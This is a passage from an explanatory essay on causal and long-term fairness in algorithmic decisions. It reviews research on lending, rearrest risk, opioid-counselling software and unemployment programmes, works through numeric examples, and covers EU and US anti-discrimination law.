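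Effects along different paths can cancel out. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim that Silva discusses, A is gender, performance is X = −A + U_X and salary is Y = A + X + U_Y. Substituting for X gives Y = U_X + U_Y, so gender has no overall effect on salary. Yet the employer pays group 1 an extra unit for the same performance, which offsets that group's lower performance. Plečko and Bareinboim see this as a weakness of counterfactual fairness. Silva replies that he and his colleagues designed the criterion to choose information for a prediction, not to judge an existing outcome such as a salary, and that path-specific versions can separate the two effects. By that standard, time to rearrest also falls outside the original criterion's purpose.

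### Reporting a range

When several causal models fit the data, researchers can report the range of answers the models allow. In the housing example, a member of the minority has a 30% chance of rearrest because his housing is unstable. Different models may imply different chances for him had he belonged to the majority.

If housing is background, his risk as a member of the majority would still be 30%. If housing is an effect of race, his risk depends on how many people would have unstable housing whichever group they belonged to. We know that 60% of people would have it as members of the minority and 30% as members of the majority, but nobody observes the same person in both groups. If everyone who would have unstable housing in the majority would also have it in the minority, then half of the minority members with unstable housing would have had it in the majority too, and his risk would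 be 20%. If nobody would have unstable housing in both groups, his risk would be 10%. The effect of race on his risk is therefore between 10 and 20 points if housing is an effect of race, and between 0 and 20 points if we don't know whether it is.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If we assume that belonging to the minority never improves anyone's housing, the first extreme must be true, and the effect is exactly 10 points. But this assumption helps only if we have already decided that housing is an effect of race.

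*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, published in October 2025, automates this kind of calculation. Its algorithm searches for all causal graphs compatible with the data, and the researchers discard those that contradict what they know about the subject. For each remaining graph, the algorithm draws many values of the fairness measure that fit both the graph and the data. It then pools the values and reports an interval. The method does not assume that effects are linear, but it works only with categorical variables.

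The paper's analysis of the COMPAS data found a positive spurious effect on the risk score when race changes from any other to African-American. In the paper's illustrative graph, such an effect could come from birthplace, which historical segregation links to race. This would fit the idea that part of the racial difference in scores reflects circumstances that predate the defendants' births. The finding concerns the score, not what happened after release.

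Pooling can hide a result that only a few graphs imply. The algorithm draws the same number of values from each graph, and a 95% interval then cuts off the top and bottom 2.5% of all the values. If 49 graphs imply no effect of race and one implies an effect of 6 points, that one graph supplies only 2% of the values, so the interval leaves them out. But the number of graphs that imply a result is not evidence that it is right. For a dispute like the one over housing, reporting a separate range for each graph would be more informative, because readers could see which assumption produces which verdict.

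A range also covers only the models the researchers considered. All of these graphs treat race as a variable separate from housing and criminal record, an assumption that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. If the graphs don't specify when the change of race takes place, two researchers can report different ranges from the same data because one changes race from birth and the other from release.

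## Can fairness be defined over a whole sequence of decisions?

Researchers have defined fairness over a sequence of decisions as equality in the last decision, in every decision, in people's qualifications at the end, or in how much those qualifications improve. Lookahead counterfactual fairness covers one decision and the outcome that follows it. With many rounds, a researcher also has to choose when to measure and which past events to hold fixed when the protected attribute changes.

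### Equal decisions in the last round

Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, draw one causal graph that covers all rounds of decisions. In their lending example, race affects an applicant's finances at the start, finances affect the first loan decision, that decision affects finances in the second round, and so on. Race can also affect any decision directly if the bank uses it. Hu and Zhang measure long-term unfairness as the effect of race on the last decision along the paths through finances and earlier decisions.

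The calculation simulates the applicants twice under the bank's rule, with race set to one value and then the other wherever it affects finances. The rule itself receives the same value of race both times, which blocks the direct effect of race. The long-term gap is the difference between the two approval rates in the last round. Modellers can leave out paths through attributes that they consider legitimate grounds for a decision and that the bank's decisions don't change.

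A separate short-term criterion limits the effect of race in each round, whether directly or through attributes that stand in for race. Hu and Zhang have in mind laws such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bars lenders from basing decisions on race. To train a lending rule, they minimise a weighted sum of prediction errors, the long-term gap and the short-term gap. Each new rule changes the future applicants, so they simulate the population that the rule would produce, retrain on it, and repeat until the rule stops changing.

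They tested the method on 5,000 simulated applicants over five rounds.

| Lending rule | Accuracy, round 5 | Direct effect of group, round 5 | Long-term gap, round 1 | Long-term gap, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.917 | 0.174 | 0.058 | 0.340 |
| Demographic parity | 0.725 | 0.232 | 0.180 | 0.481 |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.814 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.352 |
| Hu and Zhang's method | 0.692 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.002 |

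The long-term gap still grew under both one-round criteria, and it became largest under demographic parity. In a second test, which started from Taiwanese credit card records, both criteria ended with a smaller gap than the unconstrained rule (0.397 and 0.295, against 0.433). So these experiments don't support a general claim that one-round criteria make long-term gaps worse.

Part of the growth probably comes from the simulation's design. In each round, the simulation adds 1.0 to one group's financial variables and 0.2 to the other's, whatever the bank decides. The causal graph Hu and Zhang describe has no arrow for this accumulation.

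Hu and Zhang's criterion also concerns the last decision, not the applicants' finances. A bank that lent by lottery would satisfy both the short-term and the long-term criterion, even if one group grew steadily poorer than the other. The accuracy of Hu and Zhang's rule fell from 0.801 in the first round to 0.692 in the fifth, which is consistent with the rule closing the gap partly by giving less weight to finances.

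### Equal qualifications at the end

Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, avoid the lottery problem by comparing the applicants' features instead of the decisions. They measure the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' feature distributions in a late round T. For credit scores, this is the smallest average number of points by which one group's scores would have to change to match the other group's distribution.

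They prove that a small distance also limits the gap in decisions, as long as the lender ignores group membership and its approval probability changes smoothly with credit score. If that probability rises by at most half a percentage point per credit point, and the distance is 10 points, approval rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points. This guarantee doesn't cover a fixed cutoff, because the approval probability jumps at the cutoff.

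Group membership affects qualifications in round T both through the bank's decisions, which the bank can change, and through other routes, such as customers avoiding a person's business. To bring the total effect to zero, the effect through the decisions has to cancel the rest, so the bank must favour the disadvantaged group. But a ban on using group membership limits how far it can do so. Hu and colleagues give the example of lending strictly by credit score, which seems fair in each round but might not narrow the gap in scores. Favouring the disadvantaged group would narrow the gap, but risks what critics call reverse discrimination.

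The recurrence for a person's standing shows how large the conflict is. As before, ρ is the share of a gap that carries over to the next period, and c is what the surroundings take away from the disadvantaged group in each period. If the decision adds D to a person's standing in one group and Ď in the disadvantaged group, then

$$\text{gap}(t+1) = \rho \cdot \text{gap}(t) + c + (D - \check D)$$

The gap closes in the next period only if Ď exceeds D by ρ · gap + c. With ρ = 0.9, c = 1 and a gap of 10, the disadvantaged version of the person needs 10 units more in the first period. After that, they need 1 unit more in every period to keep the gap closed.

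A bank can also narrow the gap without using group membership, by giving more to anyone with low standing. This rule isn't counterfactually fair, because standing depends on group membership. The table compares it with two other rules.

| Decision rule | Long-run gap if c = 1 | If c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision for both versions of a person | 10 | fades, halving about every 7 periods |
| Group-blind, 0.3 units more for each unit of standing a person lacks | 2.5 | fades, halving in under 2 periods |
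| Group-conscious, adding whatever closes the gap | 0 | closes in one period |

A rule that depends only on standing cannot keep the gap at zero while c is positive. Once both versions of a person have the same standing, they get the same decision, and their surroundings then reopen the gap. Group-blind decisions are compatible with long-run equality if old gaps fade and nothing outside the decisions adds new disadvantage. When new disadvantage does arise, the bank has to keep compensating for it, which requires knowing who is affected.

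In lending, such compensation isn't always possible, because a loan to someone who will default lowers their standing. Hu and colleagues accept that changing decisions alone may not always achieve equality, and they leave the exact conditions to later work. To find a compromise, they train a neural network on past data to model how features evolve. They then train a lending rule on data generated by this network, penalizing errors, the gap in round T and direct use of group membership.

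On simulated loans and on data that started from the Taiwanese records, this method did about as well on both kinds of fairness as Hu and Zhang's, which was given the simulation's true equations. Lending rules without long-term constraints were more accurate but did not reduce the gaps. However, the same network produced both the training and evaluation data, so if it had learned the dynamics wrongly, the evaluation would not reveal the error.

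### Counterfactual fairness in every round

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) stay closer to the 2017 definition in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*. In reinforcement learning, software learns from records of past decisions and their results which decisions bring the most benefit over time. Wang and colleagues require each decision to be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group and received the same earlier decisions.

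Let h_t be a person's record up to round t, including their group a and the earlier decisions d₁ to d_{t−1}. Write D_t(a′; d₁, …, d_{t−1}) for the decision that results from setting the protected attribute to a′ while keeping both the background variables and the earlier decisions. The criterion is that, for every round, record, decision d and alternative value a′,

$$P\big(D_t(a'; d_1,\dots,d_{t-1}) = d \mid h_t\big) = P\big(D_t(a; d_1,\dots,d_{t-1}) = d \mid h_t\big)$$

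Keeping the earlier decisions matters a great deal if they were unfair. Suppose a bank lends to everyone in group 0 in the first year and refuses everyone in group 1. A repaid loan raises a credit score by 75 points, and group membership has no other effect on scores. In the second year, the bank starts lending to anyone with a score of at least 650, regardless of group. A woman in group 1 with a score of 600 would have repaid a loan in either year.

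| | First-year decision | Score in second year | Second-year decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | refusal | 600 | refusal |
| Group changed, earlier decision kept | refusal | 600 | refusal |
| Group changed, earlier decision allowed to change | loan | 675 | loan |

The criterion compares the first two rows, so the refusals in the second year and every later year count as fair. The woman's score stays at 600, while in the third row it rises by another 75 points with each loan she repays. The new rule satisfies counterfactual fairness in every round, but the damage from the first year keeps growing.

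Wang and colleagues give two reasons for holding earlier decisions fixed in the counterfactual. First, if those decisions could change, the verdict on a new rule would depend on how previous decision-makers behaved. Second, nobody can undo past decisions, so they define fairness as a duty that applies from now on. This resembles starting the counterfactual history late, except that the effects of group membership on everything other than the decisions still go back to the beginning.

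They also describe a stricter criterion, which requires a decision to be the same whatever earlier decisions the person received. The bank in the example would have to subtract the effect of any earlier loan from the score, so the woman and her counterfactual self would both count as having 600 points. This removes the difference left by the first year, but it also discards useful information. If a first loan really makes people better able to repay, the bank cannot take that into account, even if it had good reasons for making that loan.

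If every decision has been counterfactually fair from the first round, changing a person's group would not have changed the earlier decisions, so it makes no difference whether we hold them fixed or let them change. The choice matters when an institution adopts a fair rule after years of unfair ones, as is usual in lending and criminal justice.

### A programme against opioid misuse

Wang and colleagues developed their method for PowerED, a 12-week trial for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, software used a patient's reports of pain and opioid use to assign an automated call of under five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. Hispanic Americans often report fewer painful conditions even though they are more sensitive to pain, so such software might give them less counselling than they need.

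To correct for this, the method estimates what each patient would have reported in every group. Suppose average pain scores in the first week are 6 in group 0 and 4 in group 1. A patient in group 1 reports 5, which is 1 above her group's average, so her estimated score in group 0 is 7.

The second week's score depends on the first week. Suppose that, after the call she received, the model predicts 0.8 times the previous score in group 1, and 0.8 times the previous score plus 1 in group 0. It predicts 4 for her, and she reports 4.5, which is 0.5 more than predicted. In group 0, it would have predicted 0.8 × 7 + 1 = 6.6, and adding the same 0.5 gives 7.1. The software bases its decision on both scores, 7.1 and 4.5. Her counterpart in group 0 would report 7.1 and have the same pair of scores, so the software makes the same decision for both.

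This calculation assumes that the effects of background variables on the score are additive. Zhang and colleagues relaxed that assumption in August 2026 by matching ranks. If scores in the first week are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 0, a report of 5 puts the patient at the 69th percentile of her group. Her estimated score in group 0 is that group's 69th percentile, which is 6.5 instead of the earlier 7. The method still assumes that she would have had the same rank in either group. Silva's objection to group-relative scores also applies, because nobody observes both ranks for the same person.

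Both teams analysed records of 207 PowerED patients. The table gives the estimated share of weekly decisions that would have differed if the patient had belonged to another group.

| Protected attribute | Attribute used (2025) | Attribute left out (2025) | Additive method (2025) | Attribute left out (2026) | Additive method (2026) | Rank matching (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
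| Age | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sex | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Ethnicity | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method greatly improves fair access to counselling. That is true compared with software that uses the protected attribute, but the software in the trial did not use it. Compared with leaving the attribute out, the additive method brought small improvements in 2025 and mixed results in 2026. Rank matching did clearly better for ethnicity and education but slightly worse for sex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that leaving sex out had already removed most of the unfairness, so errors in the estimates outweighed any further gain.

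These figures also depend on estimates of what patients would have reported had they belonged to another group. Zhang and colleagues computed their estimates with the same rank-matching procedure they were testing, which probably biases the results in its favour.

The analysis also provides little evidence about how much fairness reduces the total benefit to patients. In 2025, the estimated total benefit was between 56.9 and 57.3 for software that used the attribute, and between 56.9 and 57.1 for the additive method. Choosing calls at random, which is perfectly fair by this criterion, gave between 56.5 and 56.7, only about 1% less. If it hardly matters which patients get which calls, no fairness constraint can reduce the benefit much. In simulations with stronger effects, both teams found that the fairer methods generally achieved less total benefit.

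### Equal gains in qualification

*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) compares how much people's qualifications improve over the whole period. Its criterion, qualification gain parity, requires the expected total gain to be the same whichever group we assign people to, with the decision rule in place throughout.

Equal gains preserve any initial gap. If two groups begin with average scores of 640 and 600 and both gain 30 points, they are still 40 points apart. Lear and Zhang therefore add a version of the criterion with an imaginary earlier round in which both groups have the same distribution of qualifications. The initial gap then counts as a gain for the advantaged group, and the other group has to gain more later to make up for it.

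The result also depends on how we measure a gain. In their experiments, Lear and Zhang use the change in the cube of a person's credit level, reasoning that progress is harder near the top. By that measure, moving from level 8 to level 9 counts for 217 and moving from 2 to 3 counts for 19, so one person's move from 8 to 9 offsets eleven people's moves from 2 to 3.

They split the gap in gains into three parts. Suppose a bank lends to a person in the advantaged group in the first of two rounds, which raises her level by 1. In the second round she gets no loan, but her level rises by another 0.5 because people at her new level tend to improve without one. The bank refuses a person in the disadvantaged group both times, and his level falls by 0.2 per round for reasons unrelated to the bank.

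| Part of the gain | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: from the loan itself | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Delayed: from being better placed afterwards | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spurious: what would have happened without any loans | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.9 |

In Lear and Zhang's split, "spurious" includes real effects of group membership that don't pass through the decisions, much like c in the recurrence, whereas in Plečko and Bareinboim's toolkit it refers to common causes. No lending rule can change the spurious part. To bring the total to zero, the direct and delayed parts would have to sum to −0.4, so the bank would have to favour the disadvantaged group.

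Lear and Zhang also find a case in which short-term and long-term goals agree. The short-term criterion, *benefit fairness* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023), requires that people who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. If loan benefits have the same distribution in both groups throughout the process, benefit fairness makes the direct part of the gap zero.

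If the distributions differ, the two goals conflict. Suppose that a loan raises the level by 1 for 60% of one group and 30% of the other, and does nothing for the rest. A bank that lends to exactly those who benefit satisfies benefit fairness, but the groups' average direct gains are 0.6 and 0.3. Lear and Zhang suggest adjusting the measure of gain so that the benefit no longer depends on the group. This would reconcile the criteria, but it wouldn't by itself improve anyone's position. Even when benefits have the same distribution in both groups, the delayed and spurious parts can remain.

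They tested their rules in the lending simulation that D'Amour and colleagues released, using repayment probabilities from two loan datasets. Their methods left smaller gaps in gains than three alternatives, and the version without benefit fairness earned competitive profits. Adding benefit fairness tended to reduce profit. It also reduced the gap in gains further in one of the three settings but made little difference to it in the other two. Training reduced the direct part of the gap much more than the delayed part, so the lending rule mainly affected immediate outcomes.

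### Equal underlying causes

Tang and colleagues argue that equal records are not enough if the causes behind them still differ. Someone can change the income figure on an application without becoming better able to repay. Their criterion, *K-step tier balancing*, therefore requires the hidden tier that determines repayment to be statistically independent of the protected attribute after K rounds of decisions. It does not constrain the decisions along the way, so the bank may use group membership.

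The bank can't observe the tier, but it can learn about it from borrowers' repayments, because people in each tier repay at exactly that tier's rate. The bank must lend to people before it can see whether they repay, so it again has no records for the applicants it refuses.

Tang and colleagues measure progress by checking whether the average difference between the tiers a person would have in each group shrinks from one round to the next. They treat a difference of zero as equivalent to tier balancing, but zero difference is a stronger requirement. Suppose half the population would have a tier of 0.8 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, and the other half the reverse. Both groups then have the same mix of tiers, so the tiers are balanced, yet every person's tier depends on their group. Tier balancing had the same weakness in the coin-toss example.

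Their proof that one round of decisions can't generally balance the tiers is a reason to plan over many rounds, but it doesn't show that doing so will balance them.

### Helping people over several rounds

Another approach leaves the decision rule alone and changes the applicants' circumstances. *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* (Gumucio and Zhang, 2026) presents SCARF, which plans help for each person over several rounds. The paper's example is job training for applicants who don't yet meet an employer's criteria. SCARF chooses which features to improve, for whom and when, within a single budget covering all people and rounds. A causal model estimates how improving one feature changes others.

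SCARF is designed to equalize approval rates in each round and to make the two groups' feature distributions similar over time. Gumucio and Zhang prove that, if extra help always improves things but with diminishing returns, spreading it over several rounds is never worse than giving it all in the last one. Suppose training raises a skill by the square root of the hours in each round. Four hours in the last round raise the skill by 2, while one hour in each of four rounds raises it by 4. The advantage in this example depends on the skill lasting. If only 20% carried over from one round to the next, the four separate hours would raise the skill by only about 1.25 in total.

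In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, SCARF balanced short-term and long-term fairness better than the alternatives. Repeating a plan designed for a single decision could make unfairness compound.

This approach moves the conflict between long-run equality and group-blind treatment from hiring to training. An employer can apply the same standard to everyone, while the training programme gives more help to the group that faces more obstacles. If c stays positive, this extra help has to continue in every round. People who object to unequal hiring decisions may find unequal training budgets easier to accept, though the programme still treats people differently because of their group.

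### What the methods take for granted

The criteria all depend on a causal model, and most of the models rest on an assumed answer to the disputed question about background disadvantage. Hu and colleagues assume that the unobserved causes of different variables are independent, and Lear and Zhang assume that nothing affects both group membership and qualifications. Under these assumptions, the effects of a mortgage refused to someone's grandmother count as effects of that person's own race. The resulting measure of long-term unfairness may be the one we want, but it would be smaller if we treated inherited wealth as background.

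The methods also assume that the dynamics stay the same. Suppose a bank has learned to add 1 unit per period to the standing of disadvantaged applicants, which exactly offsets c = 1. If discrimination by customers then falls by half and the bank doesn't notice, the gap settles at 5 units in favour of the group that used to be behind, with ρ = 0.9. If discrimination instead rises by half, the gap settles at 5 units in the original direction. Tang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that society changes much more slowly than a bank makes decisions. That is reasonable over a few months of lending, but less so over the years in which people build up wealth or criminal records.

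Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Hu and colleagues say their approach needs data on the same individuals over time, which the common fairness datasets lack. They took only the first round of their partly synthetic data from the Taiwanese credit card records and generated the rest with their own rules. The exceptions are PowERED, which followed real patients for only 12 weeks, and the Intern Health Study, which Zhang and colleagues also analysed.

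Four of these papers also share an author, Lu Zhang of the University of Arkansas, so they aren't independent confirmations of one another. The conflict they describe follows from the arithmetic whenever sources outside the decisions keep adding disadvantage, so it doesn't depend on their experiments. Its size in practice depends on ρ and c, which none of the papers measures in a real population.

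The Florida records are not enough to check any of these criteria. Checking them would require information on each defendant's housing, work and contact with the police in every period after release, and an estimate of how the court's decision changed all three.

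## What can be changed or monitored outside the algorithm?

Institutions can forecast how a policy will affect a gap before adopting it, change what happens to people after a decision, and track outcomes for years. People disagree about whether a decision-maker has a duty to do any of this when other people's behaviour widens the gap.

### Who answers for a widening gap?

On the narrow view, a decision-maker answers only for its own decision. A bank controls who gets a loan, but not whether customers then avoid a Black owner's shop. If the bank must make up for the customers' discrimination, they face no consequences for it, and the bank has to favour one group for as long as it continues. In an August proposal, the US housing department (HUD, 2026) argues that liability for unintended disparities pushes organisations to use race deliberately to balance their results, which raises serious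 constitutional problems. It adds that an organisation may not know about a disparity unless it pays for an investigation.

Zhang and Hosoi start from the broad view that a decision-maker who can foresee a widening gap must take it into account. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described injustices that arise although nobody in particular is to blame. Nobody is responsible for such injustices if people answer only for their own decisions. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, argue that we often can't judge a prediction without knowing how it will be used. For example, an employment office can use a score for the risk of long-term unemployment to give training to the people most at risk, or to give up on them.

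The narrow view is a good argument against requiring a bank to offset other people's discrimination, but a weaker one against requiring it to consider the future effects of its own lending. Suppose two lending rules earn the same profit, but one would double the gap within ten years. A bank that knowingly picks that rule can't put all the blame on its customers. The case for considering future effects is even stronger for a public employment service, because its purpose is to get people into work. Zezulka and Genin ask only for a good-faith forecast, and they don't claim that one measure of inequality outweighs all others.

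### Forecasting the gap before deployment

Zezulka and Genin's *prospective fairness* approach compares inequality in outcomes before a policy starts with the inequality likely to follow. They point out that a score meeting equalised odds or calibration in training will violate that criterion once its use changes who gets help, because the help changes the outcomes. Causal criteria such as counterfactual fairness are less likely to fail for this reason.

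To make the forecast, write A for gender, X for the other recorded traits, D for the programme a person receives and Y = 1 for long-term unemployment. The rate for each gender under the new policy is then

$$P_{\text{new}}(Y{=}1 \mid a) = \sum_{x,d} P_{\text{old}}(Y{=}1 \mid a,x,d)\; P_{\text{old}}(x \mid a)\; P_{\text{new}}(d \mid a,x)$$

Existing records supply the first two factors: how people with given traits fared in each programme, and how common those traits are. The third factor is the new allocation rule, which the office can write down in advance. Zezulka and Genin prove that the formula is correct under five assumptions:

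1. A person's recorded outcome is the one that their programme produced.
2. The records include everything that affected both the choice of programme and the outcome.
3. The new policy gives nobody a programme that people with the same traits never received before.
4. Each programme works as well as before for people with the same traits.
5. The mix of people who become unemployed stays the same.

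To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose 60% of unemployed women and 40% of unemployed men are at high risk, and the office has training places for 20% of all unemployed people. Training lowers the chance of long-term unemployment from 60% to 45% for high-risk people and from 20% to 15% for the rest.

| Who gets the training | Women | Men | Gap in points | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
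| People chosen at random | 41.8% | 34.2% | 7.6 | 38.0% |
| High-risk people | 40.4% | 33.6% | 6.8 | 37.0% |
| High-risk people, with equal places for women and men | 41.0% | 33.0% | 8.0 | 37.0% |

Reserving equal places widens the gap because more women than men are at high risk. It moves training from high-risk women to high-risk men, and the overall rate stays the same.

### The Swiss case study

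Zezulka and Genin found the same pattern in Swiss records of people who registered as unemployed in 2003. They used the records of 64,296 people from the German-speaking cantons, half to fit the models and half for the simulation. In the simulation half, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, meaning they stayed out of work for twelve months after their programme began.

Vocational and computer courses cut long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, but fewer than 3% of people attended one. Job-search programmes were much more common and raised long-term unemployment by about 3 points.

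The simulation used predicted risk to decide who got programme places first. One ranking started with the people at highest risk, as the employment service in Flanders does when deciding whom to contact, and another started with the middle of the risk range, as Austria planned. Zezulka and Genin also constrained the risk scores to come close to demographic parity or equality of opportunity between women and men. The table shows the Flemish ranking when each person gets the available programme with the best estimated effect for them.

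| Places and constraint on the score | Women | Men | Gap in points | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in 2003 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 | 41.4% |
| Existing places, no constraint | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 | 38.6% |
| Existing places, demographic parity | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 | 38.6% |
| Existing places, equality of opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 | 38.6% |
| Five times the places, no constraint | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 | 34.6% |
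| Five times the places, demographic parity | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 | 34.5% |
| Five times the places, equality of opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 | 34.5% |

The constraints lowered women's risk scores, so women got fewer places in the effective programmes. Zezulka and Genin also conclude that the constraints hampered efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall, but their results don't support this, because the overall rates with and without a constraint differ by at most 0.1 points.

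The Austrian ranking, which its advocates defend as efficient, gave the same overall rates as the Flemish one. Its gender gaps were slightly larger, at 3.4 points with existing places and 1.2 points with five times as many. Choosing the right programme for each person mattered more than the ranking. With existing places and the Flemish ranking, the overall rate was 38.6% when people got the best available programme and 40.0% when they got a random one.

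Comparisons between simulated policies are more reliable than comparisons with the observed rates. The gap between non-citizens and citizens was 15.8 points in the records, but only 11.4 in the simulation with existing places and random programmes. Some of this fall may be an artefact, because a model that smooths out differences between people narrows gaps by itself. The estimated overall benefits are probably too high as well, because the simulation assigns each person the programme with the best estimate and then uses the same estimates to evaluate the result. Overestimates that arise by chance are therefore counted as benefits. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in these estimates.

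The fifth assumption matters most for gaps that compound. It rules out the possibility that people whom a policy fails become unemployed again later with worse records. Zezulka and Genin concede that the assumption is strictly false, but hope that the effect is small because far more people are employed than unemployed. The formula therefore forecasts the gap after only one round, so an office that wants to know the gap after later rounds has to keep measuring it.

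### Changing what a decision leads to

Zhang and Hosoi change the consequences of a prediction rather than the prediction itself. In their lending model, each applicant has some chance of paying on time, and the bank approves everyone above a cutoff. An approved borrower's chance rises after a timely payment and falls after a late one. They compare three policies: changing only the cutoff, reducing the penalty for late payment for everyone, and reducing it only for the disadvantaged group. They assume the same resources allow a reduction twice as large if it goes to one group instead of both.

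Suppose borrowers in one group have an 80% chance of paying on time and those in the other have a 70% chance. A timely payment raises a borrower's chance by 5 percentage points, and a late one lowers it by 10. The table shows the average chance after one round if the bank approves everyone.

| Penalty for a late payment | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap in points | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
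| 10 points for everyone | 82.0% | 70.5% | 11.5 | 76.25% |
| 7.5 points for everyone | 82.5% | 71.25% | 11.25 | 76.88% |
| 5 points for the disadvantaged group only | 82.0% | 72.0% | 10.0 | 77.0% |

Helping only the disadvantaged group gives both the smallest gap and the highest average. Its members pay late 30% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group, so the same reduction in the penalty prevents more damage among them. This explains a result that Zhang and Hosoi call counterintuitive. In their twenty-round simulations of invented populations, a policymaker who cared mainly about total benefit often did best by helping only the disadvantaged group.

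A policymaker who cared mainly about equality often did best by changing only the cutoff, which narrowed the gap by making the advantaged group worse off. Zhang and Hosoi see this as a reason to reject equality as the sole aim. But their published formula for total benefit adds the absolute size of each group's change, so a loss raises the total as much as an equal gain. If the simulations used the formula as printed, they overstated the cutoff policy's benefit. That error would not explain the preference for targeted help, which also appears in the one-round calculation.

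Zhang and Hosoi then simulated mortgages in Massachusetts. Public data on 2021 applications include race but not repayment, so they fitted a model of late payment to 8,867 loans from early 2017 in the records of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, which omit race, and applied it to the 2021 applicants. When the loss from a late payment was twice the gain from a timely one, the best cutoff still left a gap after 25 rounds, with an average chance of timely payment of about 0.94 for white applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants.

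When there were enough resources to cut the penalty substantially, the best policy for these applicants was to cut it for everyone. If the penalty for a late payment was smaller than the reward for a timely one, both groups ended up paying reliably and the choice of policy hardly mattered. So the mortgage simulation does not show that targeted help is always more efficient. The simulation is also rough, because the two datasets shared only four usable predictors and the application data lacked credit scores. The model re-examines every household in every round, which real lenders don't do.

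A lender or government could reduce the penalty by making credit scores drop less after one late payment, or by letting borrowers postpone payments during a crisis. Zhang and Hosoi think the model may fit renting better than mortgages, since a single missed rent payment more often leads to an eviction filing. For risk scores in criminal justice, they suggest shorter incarceration and more social services, so that less depends on the score.

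### One-off help and lasting change

A one-off subsidy can raise people's credit scores at once, but the gap between groups may return. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024) models lending as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for a person's next credit score depend on the present score but not on earlier ones. If people can eventually get from any score to any other, and scores don't move in fixed cycles, each group's scores settle into a long-run distribution that doesn't depend on where they started. The subsidy's effect is therefore temporary, but a change in the lending rule, in how scores respond to decisions or in borrowers' chances of repaying can alter the long-run distribution.

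The recurrence for the gap behaves the same way when ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.9 and c = 1, the long-run gap is 10. A one-time subsidy that cuts the gap to 5 loses half its effect in about seven periods, whereas permanently halving c lowers the long-run gap to 5.

But one-off help can have lasting effects when people get stuck. In Zhang and Hosoi's model, a refused applicant stays refused forever, so a single grant that lifts someone over the cutoff can change their prospects permanently. In the earlier example where gaps above 3 are self-reinforcing, cutting the gap once from 3.5 to 2.5 would be enough to keep it there.

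Rateike and colleagues propose that the lender adopt one fixed rule that leads to a fair long-run state, and that subsidies protect people in the meantime. In their simulations, outside interventions could keep lending fair while the rule took effect. They prefer a fixed rule because loans and prison releases take years to produce results, which makes frequent retraining impractical. They also object that people with the same record would get different decisions before and after an update.

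Even a fixed rule designed for the long run needs monitoring, because it depends on knowing how people respond to decisions. In a simulation based on 5,278 COMPAS records, Rateike and colleagues aimed for a gap of at most 1 percentage point between groups in how often qualified people got a favourable decision. The long-run gap was 0.9 points with the true responses, but 7.0 points with responses estimated from past data. Ten rounds of new data and updates reduced the 7.0-point gap to 1.0.

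### How the law treats later effects

Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, an apparently neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The definition doesn't specify how soon the disadvantage must appear. Zezulka and Genin, citing legal research, report that whether an algorithm worsens an existing inequality is becoming a central test under EU non-discrimination law.

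US federal agencies have moved in the opposite direction. Disparate-impact claims challenge neutral practices for their unjustified effects. The Supreme Court has allowed them in employment and housing but has not ruled on them in lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, rejects such claims under that act from July 2026. It also restricts the special programmes through which lenders can direct credit to a disadvantaged group, the kind of targeted help that Zhang and Hosoi model. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025, and HUD proposed in 2026 to remove it from its regulations. Mortgage lenders can still face claims under the Fair Housing Act because the Supreme Court's ruling stands. Civil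 rights and community groups sued over the lending rule in October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). States can also set their own rules, though lenders are challenging New Jersey's in court (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

### A monitoring schedule

Suppose a county with rearrest rates like Florida's wants to monitor low-risk defendants after release. Before anyone sees the results, it should write down the outcome, the groups, the date of each analysis and the smallest gap that would prompt action. In this example, the outcome is a first new arrest anywhere in the state, the analyses take place after 6, 12 and 24 months of follow-up, and the smallest gap that would prompt action is 1 percentage point.

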